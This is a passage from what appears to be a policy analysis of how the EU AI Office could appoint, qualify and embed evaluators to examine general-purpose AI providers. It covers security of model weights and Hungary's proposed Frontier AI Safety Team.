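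CCIA Europe opposed appointing evaluators directly from the panel. It argued that the Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations, and that members who alert the AI Office to a risk may not be impartial when they investigate it. The legal argument is weak because Article 92(2) expressly allows the Commission to appoint panel members. The concern about impartiality is more persuasive. A member who voted to issue an alert about the fictional provider might be reluctant to conclude that the alert was a false alarm. The panel's rules require the Commission to check for conflicts when it appoints a member as an evaluator, but mainly to protect the member's existing work for the panel. The Commission could avoid this problem by choosing someone who had not worked on the alert.

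### Evaluators that providers hire

The AI Office is also developing standards for the evaluators that providers hire. It held an online workshop on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's web page presenting the report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess systemic risks, and should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The page does not mention penetration testing or infrastructure security.

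The workshop invitation similarly required experience in evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and risks, and the effectiveness of safety measures. Its examples included "red-teaming" and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A company that specialises in breaking into data centres would have had trouble showing this experience unless it had also evaluated models.

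This scoring system should not be used for the Commission's own experts. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the invitation to the workshop, includes a disclaimer that the workshop did not cover requirements for the scientific panel or for independent experts appointed under Article 92. A high score could therefore help a provider show that it had hired a competent evaluator, but would not make that evaluator eligible to work for the Commission.

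If the fictional provider hires a firm to test its weight store, the contract determines what the firm examines and who sees the report. The Commission can request the report under Article 91, but it cannot order the firm to test something else. If the Commission appoints the firm instead, the Commission decides what to test and receives the results.

### Embedded evaluation

Providers can also agree to an embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This is close to the employee-level access that the Commission can demand, but it depends on the provider's consent.

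An evaluation meant to assess systemic risks may not cover the protection of model weights. But evaluators with employee accounts might notice a serious weakness without looking for it, such as being able to download the weights from one of their accounts. They may also see unreleased models, which the Commission might have no power to evaluate.

Security findings are less straightforward to publish than findings about a model's behaviour. If evaluators discovered that an old account could still decrypt the fictional provider's weights, publishing this immediately would help thieves. It would be reasonable to delay the report until the provider had closed the account, and to leave out the account's name. Removing the whole finding would be harder to justify, because readers could then mistake the report for a favourable one.

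Embedded evaluation could make it harder for the Commission to find its own experts. A confidentiality agreement is a contract even if no money changes hands, so the Commission would have to consider an embedded evaluator's agreement with one provider before appointing that evaluator to examine another provider. If every good evaluator has an agreement with a provider, the Commission will have to choose between experienced evaluators who have such agreements and less experienced ones who don't.

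Consent can also change quickly. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. She also argues that extra experts still grade a company against standards it sets itself. That is partly true of security under the Code, since each signatory defines its own Security Goal, although the Code sets a minimum.

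The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, asks what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the AI Office or another regulator should grade evaluators. Its examples of access include monitoring systems, incident records and logs of how a company uses its models internally. These could reveal an attempt to steal model weights, but none directly concerns how the weights are stored. The list is open, so a participant could propose adding a review of who can copy the weights.

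### Hungary's proposal for EU teams

Hungary wants public officials or experts to have a similar role. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), the team could join the development and testing of advanced models, assess their risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, presented the idea again in Brussels on 1 December, saying that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments needed to act.

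Unlike visiting evaluators, a FAST team would already be inside the fictional provider and could check the list of accounts every month, so the provider could not tidy it up just before an inspection. But the proposal, as Bede describes it, concerns dangerous models and does not specifically mention the theft of weights. It would also need many more people. For example, permanent teams of five at six providers (both numbers are invented) would need 30 experts, about as many as the whole evaluation unit in Stan's report.

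The EU would probably need new legislation to make providers accept such teams. Article 92 provides for evaluations of models, not a permanent presence in companies, and gives no express power to intervene while a model is still in development. In California, the teams would also need US consent. A provider could invite a team in, but the team would then have the power to stop the provider's work only as long as the invitation lasted.
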